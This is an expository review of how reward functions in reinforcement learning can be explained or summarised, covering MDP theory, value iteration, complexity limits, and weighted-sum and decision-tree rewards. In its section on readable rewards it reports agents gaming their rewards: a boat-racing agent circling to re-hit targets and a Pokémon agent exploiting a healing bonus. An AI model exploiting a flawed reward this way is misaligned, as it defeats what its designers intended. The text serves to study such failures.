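# Explaining and summarising reward functions in sequential decision problems

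## Rewards, policies and what an explanation is for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to what happens after each action, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher total over time. Engineers use the reward function to state what they want from a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, so a mistake in it tends to produce the wrong behaviour. Yet people often cannot tell what behaviour a given reward function encourages. It may be a neural network with no readable parts, and even a short formula can have consequences that its writer did not foresee. In a fairly small literature, researchers try to make reward functions understandable by writing them in readable forms, simplifying them, probing them, showing the behaviour they lead to, or describing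 them in words.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of *Reward Machines* (2020), an MDP has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, transition probabilities p (the dynamics of the problem) and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). A sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, or a rollout if it comes from running the agent.

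An action need not have one fixed result. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has the example of a robot that collects empty cans on a rechargeable battery. If it goes searching when the battery is low, it may get away with it and earn a point for each can. Or the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The state and the action are the same in both cases, which is why the reward function takes the next state as an input too. Some authors leave the next state out and write r(s, a) for the average over what may happen:

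r(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′), summed over all next states s′.

"Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. For instance, if the agent can receive a bonus only once, the state must record whether the agent has already received it.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards along a trajectory with later ones scaled down:

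G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 counts as 8 if it comes at once, 4 if it comes one step later and 2 a step after that. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the technical reason for discounting, which is that an agent could otherwise collect an infinite return in a task that never ends. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. But γ also determines how patient the agent is, and changing it can change which behaviour is best.

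A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The last quantity is the Q-value, the expected return from taking a particular action now and following a given policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ].

The reward r covers only the current step, while the Q-value Q covers that step and everything after it. The two are easy to confuse because both attach a number to an action in a state.

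A small example keeps them apart. A delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel and has two actions. "Deliver" takes the parcel to its destination, pays 10 and ends the episode. "Lap" sends the robot round a circuit past a checkpoint, pays 1 and brings it back to the junction, where it faces the same choice again. Both actions always succeed, so the whole problem fits on two lines:

- deliver: p(end | junction, deliver) = 1 and r(junction, deliver, end) = 10
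- lap: p(junction | junction, lap) = 1 and r(junction, lap, junction) = 1

The Q-value of "deliver" is 10 under every policy, because nothing comes after it. The Q-value of "lap" depends on what the robot does after it returns to the junction, and on γ, which the description doesn't specify. So someone can read the whole reward and still not know what a robot trained on it will do.

### Written rewards and learned ones

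Many rewards are formulas or code that someone wrote by hand. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists some typical ones: a walking robot gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, an agent in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A robot arm that moves objects might get +1 for each object it places and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. This reward is the sum of two terms, which a reader can examine separately. The same chapter recommends rewarding the goal and not ideas about how to reach it, because a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may find a way to capture pieces and lose the game.

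For many tasks, nobody manages to write down a good formula for the reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) describes the alternative of fitting a reward function to evidence from people. The evidence may be demonstrations, and the fitting procedure then looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highly. It may also be comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. People find relative judgements easier than absolute scores, and their relative judgements vary less.

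Learning from comparisons needs an assumption about how the person's choices relate to the reward. The usual one is that the chance of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i grows with the difference between their returns:

P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp((Gᵢ − Gⱼ) / β)).

Here G is the undiscounted sum of rewards, and β sets how noisy the choices are. With β = 1, a person who compares a trajectory worth 3 with one worth 2 picks the better one about 73% of the time. If the two are worth the same, the person picks each with equal probability. The fitting procedure searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each choice is evidence about a total, though, so the procedure has to divide that total among the individual steps without being told which ones were good.

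The result is usually a neural network. Developers also use this approach to train language models, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained against that network's scores. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for inspecting reward models, built because the usual inspection tools assume a model that outputs words, while a reward model outputs a single number. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) is motivated by the difficulty of finding out which factors drive the preferences in a black-box reward model. If the delivery robot's reward were a network of this sort, it would be a very large number of weights that produce a number for any transition, with no line that assigns 10 to a delivery.

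### Reward, policy, decision

An explanation of a reward describes what the agent's designers are asking for, either directly or through the data they collected. For the robot, this could be "10 for a delivery, 1 for each lap". An explanation of a policy describes what the agent does, such as "at the junction it always laps". An explanation of a decision gives the reason for a particular action, such as "it lapped because lapping had the higher Q-value".

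An accurate explanation of one of the three can be misleading about another. If training went badly and left the robot with a poor policy, an accurate account of that policy would be a misleading account of the reward. If someone closed the circuit, the policy explanation would go out of date, but the reward would not change. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) points out that this portability is a major reason to learn a reward rather than just a policy. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard methods for explaining single decisions can identify the inputs that influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the long-term objective.

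Most research on explaining reinforcement learning concerns policies and decisions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and sorted them by what they explain. Policies account for 176 works, single actions for 90 and sequences of actions for 13, and a work can count more than once. Rewards have no category of their own, but some works in these categories deal with them. Going by Saulières's lists, 14 works make only the reward function readable and 10 explain an action by the reward the agent expects from it. One work is in both groups, so the total is 23, less than a tenth of the papers reviewed. This count is generous, because half of the 14 express the reward as an automaton or a logical formula without having explanation as their main aim. It is also incomplete, because the 14 leave out *Understanding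 Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which applied interpretability tools directly to learned rewards and observed that earlier work had looked at policies instead.

### Who needs to understand a reward

An engineer may want to check a learned reward before training a policy on it. Jenner and Gleave give several reasons why training a policy and watching what it does is not a good enough check. Training in a complex environment can take a lot of computation, which makes it a slow way to compare candidate rewards. If the trained agent behaves badly, the engineer cannot tell whether the reward or the training caused it. Good behaviour in one environment also doesn't show how an agent trained on the same reward would behave in another, and testing every environment is usually impractical.

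A person who is teaching an agent needs instead to know what the agent currently takes the reward to be. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) considers a robot that observes its human partner's behaviour to infer what the partner wants. The partner teaches best by choosing actions that correct the robot's current errors, but this requires keeping track of the robot's estimate, which may be more than people can manage. If the robot displays its estimate, the partner can see what needs correcting. For example, a teacher who sees that the delivery robot's current estimate is 1 for the checkpoint and 0 for delivery knows what to demonstrate next.

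End users of a deployed system may also want to know what it is trying to achieve. Baier and colleagues think that explaining the objective to them can be a hard problem in itself. Objectives in sequential problems take many forms, and users readily attribute intentions to a system that acts over time, so a useful explanation may have to cover intent, beliefs and capabilities.

I would not expect one explanation to serve all of these people.

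An engineer is looking for faults, which may be rare, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* cautions that a simplified model of a reward may omit the failure that matters. A short explanation that is accurate in the usual case is more useful to an end user than one that covers rare faults.

### Features and behaviour

Sanneman and Shah sort the available techniques by what they put in front of a person. Feature-space techniques show the quantities that the reward depends on and the weight of each. Policy-space techniques show behaviour and let the person work back to the reward. The scheme is for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features:

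r(s, a, s′) = w₁f₁(s, a, s′) + w₂f₂(s, a, s′) + …

The delivery robot's reward has this form, with two features. The first has weight 10 and is 1 when the robot delivers and 0 otherwise. The second has weight 1 and is 1 when the robot passes the checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

In feature space there are three kinds of technique:

- Showing the reward function directly, with every feature and every weight.
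- Showing a subset of the features, so that a person can concentrate on the most important ones.
- Showing an abstraction, which merges several features into one or replaces them with concepts that people already have, and gives each of these a weight.

Policy space has three more:

- Demonstrating whole trajectories, such as the best one under the reward, the worst one, or the one that makes the goal easiest to guess.
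- Summarising the policy by showing what the agent does in a few selected states, for example those where a wrong action would cost the most future reward.
- Splitting the Q-values by reward term, so that a person can see how much of an action's expected return comes from each term.

Both families are meant to convey the reward weights and the behaviour they produce. Sanneman and Shah suggest using feature space when the reward has a few features that people can interpret, and policy space when the features are unreadable or their consequences are hard to think through. They proposed testing this guess on human subjects. Splitting the Q-values doesn't quite fit either family, since it names the reward terms and also shows what the agent does.

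Showing the reward function directly leaves nothing out, but Sanneman and Shah list three ways it can fail. There may be too many features to keep in mind at once, or the features may mean nothing to a human reader. A person may also understand every feature and weight but still be unable to work out an optimal plan from them.

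## Why the behaviour has to be computed before a reward can be summarised

Working out a plan from the weights can go wrong even when there are only two of them. The delivery robot gets 10 for a delivery, which ends the episode, and 1 for each lap. If it laps for ever, its return is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.8 this comes to 5, which is less than 10, so the robot delivers the parcel at once. With γ = 0.95 it comes to 20, so the robot keeps lapping and never delivers the parcel.

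The robot could also lap a few times and then deliver. The return from n laps followed by a delivery is

(1 − γⁿ) · 1/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · 10,

which is a weighted average of the value of endless laps and the value of an immediate delivery. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers in it, so these mixed plans never win. The behaviour therefore switches at a single point, γ = 0.9, where laps and delivery are both worth 10 and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

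With γ still at 0.95, changing the dynamics can change what the robot does. In this version, each lap carries a 10% chance of a breakdown just after the checkpoint, which ends the episode. The robot still gets its 1 for that lap, so the reward rule is unchanged. But each further lap now follows only 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of the lap before it. Endless laps are then worth 1/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.9, and the robot delivers again. Even a 6% chance of a breakdown is enough to make it deliver, because laps are then worth 9.3, whereas at 5% they are worth 10.3 and the robot still laps.

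| γ | Chance of breakdown per lap | Endless laps | Delivery | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 5 | 10 | deliver |
| 0.95 | none | 20 | 10 | lap for ever |
| 0.95 | 10% | about 6.9 | 10 | deliver |

"Delivery is worth ten times a checkpoint" is a true summary of the reward in every row, but the robot doesn't deliver in the second row. No summary of the reward alone could predict what the robot does in each row, because the reward is identical in all three and the behaviour isn't. Different rewards can also have the same optimal behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the best policy two subscripts, one for the environment and one for the reward, to make its dependence on both explicit.

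So a summary meant to tell people what an agent will do has to take into account the discount factor and the dynamics as well as the reward. One line of algebra is enough to combine the three in the robot's case, but most problems require an algorithm.

### Value iteration on the robot

The standard algorithm is value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, state it as a recurrence. Write vₙ(s) for the most that an agent can expect to collect in n steps from state s. Then v₀(s) = 0, and

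vₙ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

with the sum running over all next states s′. To find the best n-step plan, the algorithm tries each action, adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best plan with one step fewer, and keeps the largest total. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.

For the robot with γ = 0.95 and no breakdowns, only the junction needs a calculation, because nothing follows a delivery and the end state always has value 0.

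| Sweep | Deliver | Lap | Value of the junction | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 1 | 10 | deliver |
| 2 | 10 | 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 | 10.5 | lap |
| 3 | 10 | 1 + 0.95 × 10.5 = 10.975 | 10.975 | lap |
| 4 | 10 | 1 + 0.95 × 10.975 ≈ 11.43 | 11.43 | lap |
| 10 | 10 | 13.70 | 13.70 | lap |
| 100 | 10 | 19.94 | 19.94 | lap |

Comparing 10 with 1 is only the first sweep, and it correctly predicts that a robot with one step left will deliver. A robot with two steps left does better to lap first and then deliver. As the horizon grows, the delivery moves later, and in the limit it never happens.

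The same procedure settles the other two rows almost immediately. In the second sweep, lapping comes to 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 when γ = 0.8, and to 1 + 0.855 × 10 = 9.55 when there are breakdowns. Both are below 10, so the junction keeps its value of 10 and nothing changes from then on. (These figures are higher than the 5 and 6.9 for endless laps because they are the values of lapping once and then delivering.)

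In the table, each sweep multiplies the distance between the junction's value and its limit of 20 by 0.95, from 10 to 9.5 to 9.025. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first published in 1995) explains that each sweep shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ, and that the sweeps can stop once no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), because the resulting policy is then within ε of the best one. To guarantee that the robot's policy is within 0.1 of the best, the change has to fall below about 0.0026, which happens at sweep 105. The choice of action had been correct since sweep 2, but the stopping rule depends on how much the values are still changing.

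Value iteration can also select the wrong action for a long time. Littman and colleagues construct a problem with three states in which the agent minimises costs. One option costs nothing now and 1 at every later step. The other costs γ²/(1 − γ) now and nothing afterwards, and its total cost over an infinite horizon is slightly lower. Value iteration selects the first option until its horizon is long enough for the small costs to add up to more than the large one. By their formula, this takes nearly 60 sweeps with γ = 0.95 and about 460 with γ = 0.99. A person who reads such a reward and thinks ten or twenty steps ahead will wrongly predict what the agent does.

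### Planning, rollouts and training

Value iteration is a form of exact planning that requires the full dynamics. According to Littman and colleagues, a sweep over N states and M actions takes on the order of M × N² operations, since it may have to consider every possible next state for each state and action. With a thousand states and four actions, that is about four million operations, which is trivial for a computer. But if twenty yes-or-no facts describe the agent's situation, there are about a million states, and a sweep may take some four trillion operations. The number of sweeps also grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so more patient agents take more computation to analyse.

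Policy iteration, a related algorithm, starts from some policy, computes its exact value in every state, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If it starts from "always deliver" with γ = 0.95, the junction is worth 10. Lapping once before delivering is worth 10.5, so the algorithm switches to "always lap", which is worth 20, and stops because no switch improves on it. Littman and colleagues note that policy iteration needs no more rounds than value iteration. However, each round takes more computation, because computing a policy's exact value means solving N equations in N unknowns.

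Sampled rollouts take less computation and need only a simulator. You run a policy many times, add up the discounted rewards of each run and take the average. For the robot that always laps, with γ = 0.95 and a 10% chance of a breakdown, one run might return 1 and another close to 20, depending on how soon the breakdown comes. The returns have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the average of a hundred runs will usually be within about half a point of the true 6.9, which is accurate enough to show that endless laps are worse than delivery.

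A rollout only tests a policy we already have. Trying every policy is infeasible in all but the smallest problems, because a problem with M actions and N states has Mᴺ policies. With two actions and twenty states, that is already more than a million.

When the state space is too large for planning and nobody has a good policy to roll out, the remaining option is to train an agent on the reward and see what it does. This can take a lot of computation, even to test one version of one reward. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the early part of a 1996 Game Boy game, running 32 copies in parallel. On their hardware, one copy gets through about 392 decisions a second. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 decisions, or 26 seconds of play at that speed, and the budget grows as the agent makes progress. The agent's network gets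 an update only after 65,536 decisions, and they repeated every experiment five times because results vary between runs.

### How hard planning can get

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows with the length of the problem's description. If the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. A problem is usually called tractable only if it meets this condition. Whether planning meets it depends on how the designers describe the MDP.

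When the description lists every state, with tables for the transition probabilities and rewards, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. This was already known when Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is also complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A method for solving it very fast on many processors would therefore yield such a method for every problem in P, which most researchers think impossible. Fast parallel methods do exist when every action has only one possible result, as in the robot example without breakdowns. If the agent sees only part of its state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that these problems take more than polynomial time.

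When the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the difficulty of computing optimal behaviour depends on how that number is written. A horizon of a million steps takes only twenty binary digits to write, but value iteration needs a million sweeps to cover it. Balaji and colleagues proved that, with the horizon written in binary, deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. Their proof settled a question open since the 1987 paper, and it holds even though the description lists every state.

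In practice, people usually describe a task through variables, such as the robot's position, its battery level and whether it has the parcel, with a rule for how each variable changes, rather than listing every state. This description is far shorter than the list of states, so an algorithm that goes through the states one by one takes time exponential in the description's length. Better algorithms cannot always avoid this. *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) showed that determining whether any plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability in a task described this way is EXPTIME-complete. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

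Settling for a roughly optimal policy doesn't help in the worst case either. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011, first published in 2001) that finding a policy within a fixed amount of the best takes more than polynomial time when tasks are described compactly. However, their proof uses tasks with enormous rewards, and few practical tasks have these.

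These theorems limit what a summarising program can do. If a program could quickly and correctly report, for any compactly described task, whether an agent can reach the goal at least 90% of the time, it would solve a problem that Littman proved has no fast solution. A fast summariser must therefore sometimes describe behaviour wrongly, omit it, or leave the reader to do the slow computation.

A large computing budget does not guarantee a short summary either. The result of Balaji and colleagues makes it doubtful that optimal policies for long finite horizons always have a compact form, even one that takes a long time to find. Unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, some problems have no optimal policy that is both short to write down and simple to analyse.

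But worst-case results concern the hardest problems in a family, and a particular reward may be easy. Anyone can solve the delivery robot problem by hand. Lusena and colleagues likewise expect fast algorithms to come close to the best policy in many partially observed problems, though without a guarantee. The theorems are also about optimal behaviour. Predicting what a particular trained agent does never takes more computation than repeating its training and running it, which may be a lot but is a known amount. Reporting only the weights takes no planning, however hard the task. Such a report can mislead even when planning is easy, as the robot's table shows, and the complexity results imply that correcting it may take a lot of computation.

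### Two rewards that people could read

The best-known example of a readable reward with an unexpected result comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, which most people think is about finishing the course quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round it, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

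This is very close to the second row of the robot's table, since in both cases a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly adds up to more than the reward for finishing as intended. The scoring rule was clear, but the behaviour depended on the dynamics, because the targets came back and the lagoon had room for a boat to circle at the right pace. DeepMind (2020) said that the reward for targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The evidence is slightly weaker, because it shows only that circling scores more than finishing the course normally, and some third strategy might score more still.

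The 2025 Pokémon experiments had a reward that Pleines and colleagues designed themselves and printed in full. It is the sum of four terms:

- 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story.
- 0.005 for each map position that the agent has not yet visited in the episode.
- 2.5 times the fraction of its health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the party.
- A term for the party's total level, which grows more slowly once the total passes 22.

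A reader can work out that an event is worth 400 new positions, and that restoring one Pokémon from no health to full health is worth more than an event. With a discount factor of 0.997, an event a thousand decisions away is worth only about 0.1 now. These comparisons are correct, but like "ten times a checkpoint" they leave out how often the agent will have the chance to collect each reward.

The healing term rewards the agent when a Pokémon gains a level, visits a healing centre or takes a potion. The designers reasoned, sensibly, that all of these support progress through the game. With their usual starting Pokémon, the agent got past the first gym leader and reached the next area in 97% of evaluations. They then changed only the starting Pokémon, to Bulbasaur, and kept the same four reward terms. The agent still got that far in 94% of evaluations, but it never reached the following city,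 which the other agents they compared reached between 53% and 93% of the time. Pleines and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent exploiting the healing reward.

The agent's behaviour was just as sensitive to the exploration term. Without it, the agent reached none of the milestones. When the designers multiplied it by ten, the agent explored almost exclusively and rarely beat the first gym leader, avoiding even battles and menus to save steps for finding new positions. A careful reader might have guessed from the formula that a larger exploration bonus would mean more exploration, but it is much less obvious that the original weight supports a balanced agent and ten times that weight doesn't.

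This evidence comes from trained agents, so it cannot prove that the optimal policy for the reward would also get stuck. Pleines and colleagues report unstable training, with large differences between runs. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), which studies the same game, reports that agents often end up repeating actions, opening menus pointlessly or wandering about, even with heavily shaped rewards. Separating what the rewards favour from the effects of poor learning would require the optimal policy, which nobody can compute for a game this large.

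### When reading the reward is enough

For some problems the behaviour does follow from the reward with little or no computation.

The clearest case is a one-step decision. If the episode ends after a single action, there is no later reward, so the Q-value of an action is its average immediate reward. A robot that had to stop after one action would deliver, since a reward of 10 is more than a reward of 1. Reward models for language models are close to this case if you treat a whole answer as a single action, because the best answer is then the one with the highest score. You can score every answer on a short list and pick the best, but finding the highest-scoring answer among all possible answers is a search problem again.

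Another case is a reward for reaching one goal. Jenner and Gleave use a grid where one corner square gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, and they call this reward "readily understood". With γ below 1, earlier rewards are worth more, so an agent whose moves always succeed takes a shortest path to the goal. This holds for any map, but the path itself depends on where the walls are.

Chance complicates even this. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a safe route always takes 10 steps, while a risky one takes 2 steps half the time and 20 steps the other half. The risky route is slower on average, at 11 steps, but its expected return is 0.52 against 0.39 for the safe route, because under discounting, arriving 8 steps earlier gains more than arriving 10 steps later loses. "It takes the fastest route on average" would therefore be a wrong summary. A second source of reward would also bring back a trade-off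 like the delivery robot's.

Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, found a wider class of problems in which one can work out which rewards the agent will collect without computing the value of every state. These problems must meet strict conditions: the result of every action is certain, the process never ends, the agent can get from any state to any other, and rewards are positive and depend only on the state. Under these conditions, an optimal agent collects each reward never, once or endlessly. It ends up looping around one reward or a group of them, and may collect others on the way.

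Their method compares the possible loops from where the agent starts. If a reward r is δ steps away and the agent can return to it every φ steps, then going there and staying in the loop is worth

γ^δ · r / (1 − γ^φ).

The agent ends up in the loop with the highest value at its starting state. It also collects a one-off reward elsewhere if the detour is worth more than going straight to the loop. For example, an agent is in a corridor with γ = 0.9 and φ = 2, so it has to step off a reward and back on to collect it again. A reward of 3 lies four steps to its left and a reward of 5 lies ten steps to its right. The left-hand loop is worth 10.4 and the right-hand one 9.2, so the agent goes left and never collects the larger reward. If it had started one step further to the right, the values would have been 9.3 and 10.2, and it would have gone right.

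Repeating the comparison from every starting state gives a map of which reward attracts the agent from each state, which is already a kind of summary. Bertram and Wei also split the value at the starting state into percentages for the rewards that the agent will collect. The calculation still uses the discount factor and the distances, so it reduces the work of planning, sometimes by a lot, but doesn't replace it. The running time of the algorithm that supplies their list of candidate loops depends on the number of rewards and actions, not the number of states, so a few rewards are no harder to handle in a huge grid than in a small one.

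The delivery robot doesn't qualify, because a delivery ends the episode and the rewards depend on the action. The formula still gives the right value for the robot's laps, reducing to 1/(1 − γ) when r = 1 and φ = 1.

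## Rewards written in a readable form: weights, decision trees and code

People cannot work out the behaviour behind a reward by hand if the reward is a neural network they cannot read. One remedy is to restrict the form of the reward before learning starts, so that the learned reward is readable. Saulières calls explanations of this kind intrinsic and those added after learning post-hoc. The intrinsic forms range from lists of weights to decision trees to program code.

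### Lists of weights

The simplest form is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where w contains the weights and φ(s) the features. People usually choose the features, and an algorithm can learn the weights from comparisons. The weights are easy to learn because a trajectory's return depends only on its feature totals. If the delivery robot drives three laps and then delivers, its totals are 1 delivery and 3 checkpoints, and its undiscounted return is 10 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 13. Once the weights are fitted, the reader sees one line per feature, or only the largest weights if the list is long.

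But the size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Suppose the robot's circuit is 200 metres long and the designers replace "passed the checkpoint" with "metres driven on the circuit". The weight must change from 1 to 0.005 to keep the reward the same. The weights are now 10 and 0.005, which makes laps look negligible, but with γ = 0.95 the robot still drives laps for ever.

Bewley and colleagues wrote a formula with mixed units for a simulated jet that has to fly in formation with another:

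r = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error).

The up error is the angle between the upward directions of the two aircraft. Its weight is ten times that of distance, but if the angle is in radians, it cannot exceed about 3.14. This term therefore subtracts at most about 31 points from the reward, as much as 31 units of distance. When the aircraft are far apart, distance matters far more. Multiplying each weight by how much its feature typically varies makes the weights comparable. However, the typical variation depends on which trajectories you measure, and it changes as the agent gets better at the task.

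Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the delivery robot's reward has a third feature, which is 1 when the robot returns to the junction after a lap. Without breakdowns, the robot returns every time it passes the checkpoint, so the two features always have the same value. A weight of 1 on the checkpoint and 0 on the junction then gives the same rewards as 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. No amount of data can distinguish these weights, and a reader who saw 3 and −2 would think the designers want to discourage returning to the junction.

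These weights stop being equivalent when the dynamics change. If the robot breaks down just after the checkpoint on 6% of laps, it passes the checkpoint on those laps without returning. With weights of 1 and 0, endless laps are worth 9.3 and the robot delivers. With weights of 3 and −2, a lap that ends in a breakdown gives a reward of 3, so endless laps are worth 10.5 and the robot keeps lapping. The 30 features in the jet tasks also overlap a lot in this way. For example, the horizontal distance between the aircraft and their difference in altitude determine the total distance between them, and all three are features.

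An entry such as "feature 5: 3.0" is accurate but useless to someone who cannot look up feature 5. Showing only some of the weights can also mislead readers. If the delivery robot's list kept only the largest weight, it would show the 10 for a delivery and omit the checkpoint, which the robot pursues instead when γ = 0.95.

Weighted sums are also limited in what they can express. In another of the jet tasks, the best distance from the other aircraft is 20. A single weight on distance can only make closer always better or always worse, so someone has to define "difference from 20" as a feature beforehand. Bewley and colleagues present decision trees as a compromise between linear rewards, which can express little, and neural networks, which are hard to interpret.

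### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts each step of a trajectory by a series of tests, such as "is the altitude below 50?". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, and every leaf has a fixed reward. A reader can follow the tests from the top to see why a step received its reward, or read the whole tree as a list of rules.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced a method for learning such trees from comparisons. Finding the best tree directly is computationally intractable, so they split the problem into stages:

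1. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the algorithm gives every trajectory a score that fits the answers as well as possible.
2. It spreads each trajectory's score equally over its steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall into it.
3. It splits a leaf in two by adding a test on one feature. It tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the shares within each leaf most alike.
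4. It repeats the splitting until the tree reaches a maximum size.

When new comparisons arrive, the scores change and the tree grows again. If trajectory i has score gᵢ and Tᵢ steps, of which nᵢₗ fall into leaf l, the reward of that leaf is

rₗ = Σ nᵢₗ · (gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σ nᵢₗ, summed over all trajectories i.

Equal sharing is a crude way to assign credit, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose there are three trajectories and the first stage has recovered their true undiscounted returns. In one, the robot delivers at once and gets 10. In another, it laps three times and then delivers, for a total of 13 over four steps, or 3.25 a step. In the last, it laps four times before the recording stops and gets 4, or 1 a step. A tree with one leaf for deliveries and one for laps then has these rewards:

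- deliver: (10 + 3.25) / 2 ≈ 6.6
- lap: (3 × 3.25 + 4 × 1) / 7 ≈ 2.0

The true values are 10 for a delivery and 1 for a lap. The tree is easy to read and ranks the two actions correctly, but it overvalues laps because it assigns them part of the reward for a delivery that followed them. With γ = 0.8, the tree's rewards make endless laps worth 9.8 and a delivery 6.6, so a robot trained on them would lap where the original would deliver. More trajectories in the same proportions would produce the same values.

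Bewley and Lecue found equal sharing more robust than several more sophisticated alternatives. Equal sharing also makes every leaf traceable, because anyone can list the steps that went into its average.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley and colleagues changed the method and tested it on harder problems. They chose each split by how many more comparisons the tree would then predict correctly, and removed splits that contributed little. They also regrew the tree from scratch after each update, because trees grown from earlier versions got stuck with poor early splits.

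They also forced all leaf rewards in a tree to have the same sign. They found that this makes trade-offs easier to read, though they call the evidence anecdotal. When the agent can end the task, positive rewards encourage it to keep going and negative rewards encourage it to finish, so they used negative rewards for the landing task.

They used three tasks with the simulated jet:

- **Follow:** turn round and fly in formation with an aircraft on a straight path.
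- **Chase:** stay behind an aircraft that turns at random, without dropping below an altitude of 50.
- **Land:** approach a runway from a random starting position.

For each task they wrote a reward formula and used it, in place of a person, to answer 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, so they had a true reward to compare the learned one with. Their main measure is how much return, under the true formula, an agent loses by using the learned reward. A score of 0 means the agent does as well as one using the true formula, and 1 means it does as badly as a random policy. The table gives the median of ten repeats.

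| Task | Neural network | Tree, split by comparisons | Tree, split by the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative score means that the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward guided its planning better. The networks did better than the trees on all three tasks, but the agent's shortfall with the improved trees was at most 12% of the gap between the true formula and a random policy. The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read them all.

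Trees did worst on Follow, whose reward has the simplest formula, a weighted sum of three features. Since the reward is constant within each leaf, a tree has to approximate a steady slope with a series of steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees catch up with networks as the true reward becomes more complex, but three tasks are too few to establish this. For a reward like the one in Follow, a list of weights would be shorter and more accurate than a tree.

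On Follow and Land, the improved trees predicted more of the comparisons correctly than the networks did, but agents performed worse with the trees. So how well a reward predicts people's choices is not a reliable guide to the behaviour it will produce.

A tree's advantage is that people can read it. Bewley and colleagues did so with their best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. The true formula penalises deviating from the ideal distance of 20, losing sight of the other aircraft, rolling, and dropping below an altitude of 50. It subtracts 100 points for each step below that altitude. The tree split on altitude at exactly 50 and gave a low reward below it, and agents trained on it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 trajectories.

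Reading the tree also exposed several faults. The smallest distance threshold in any test was 43.3, so no test distinguished the ideal distance of 20 from a distance of 40. Some tests used features that are not in the true formula, such as closing speed. One leaf was based on a single step from one trajectory. It had a high reward because that trajectory was among the ten best, even though the aircraft were more than 73 units apart at that step.

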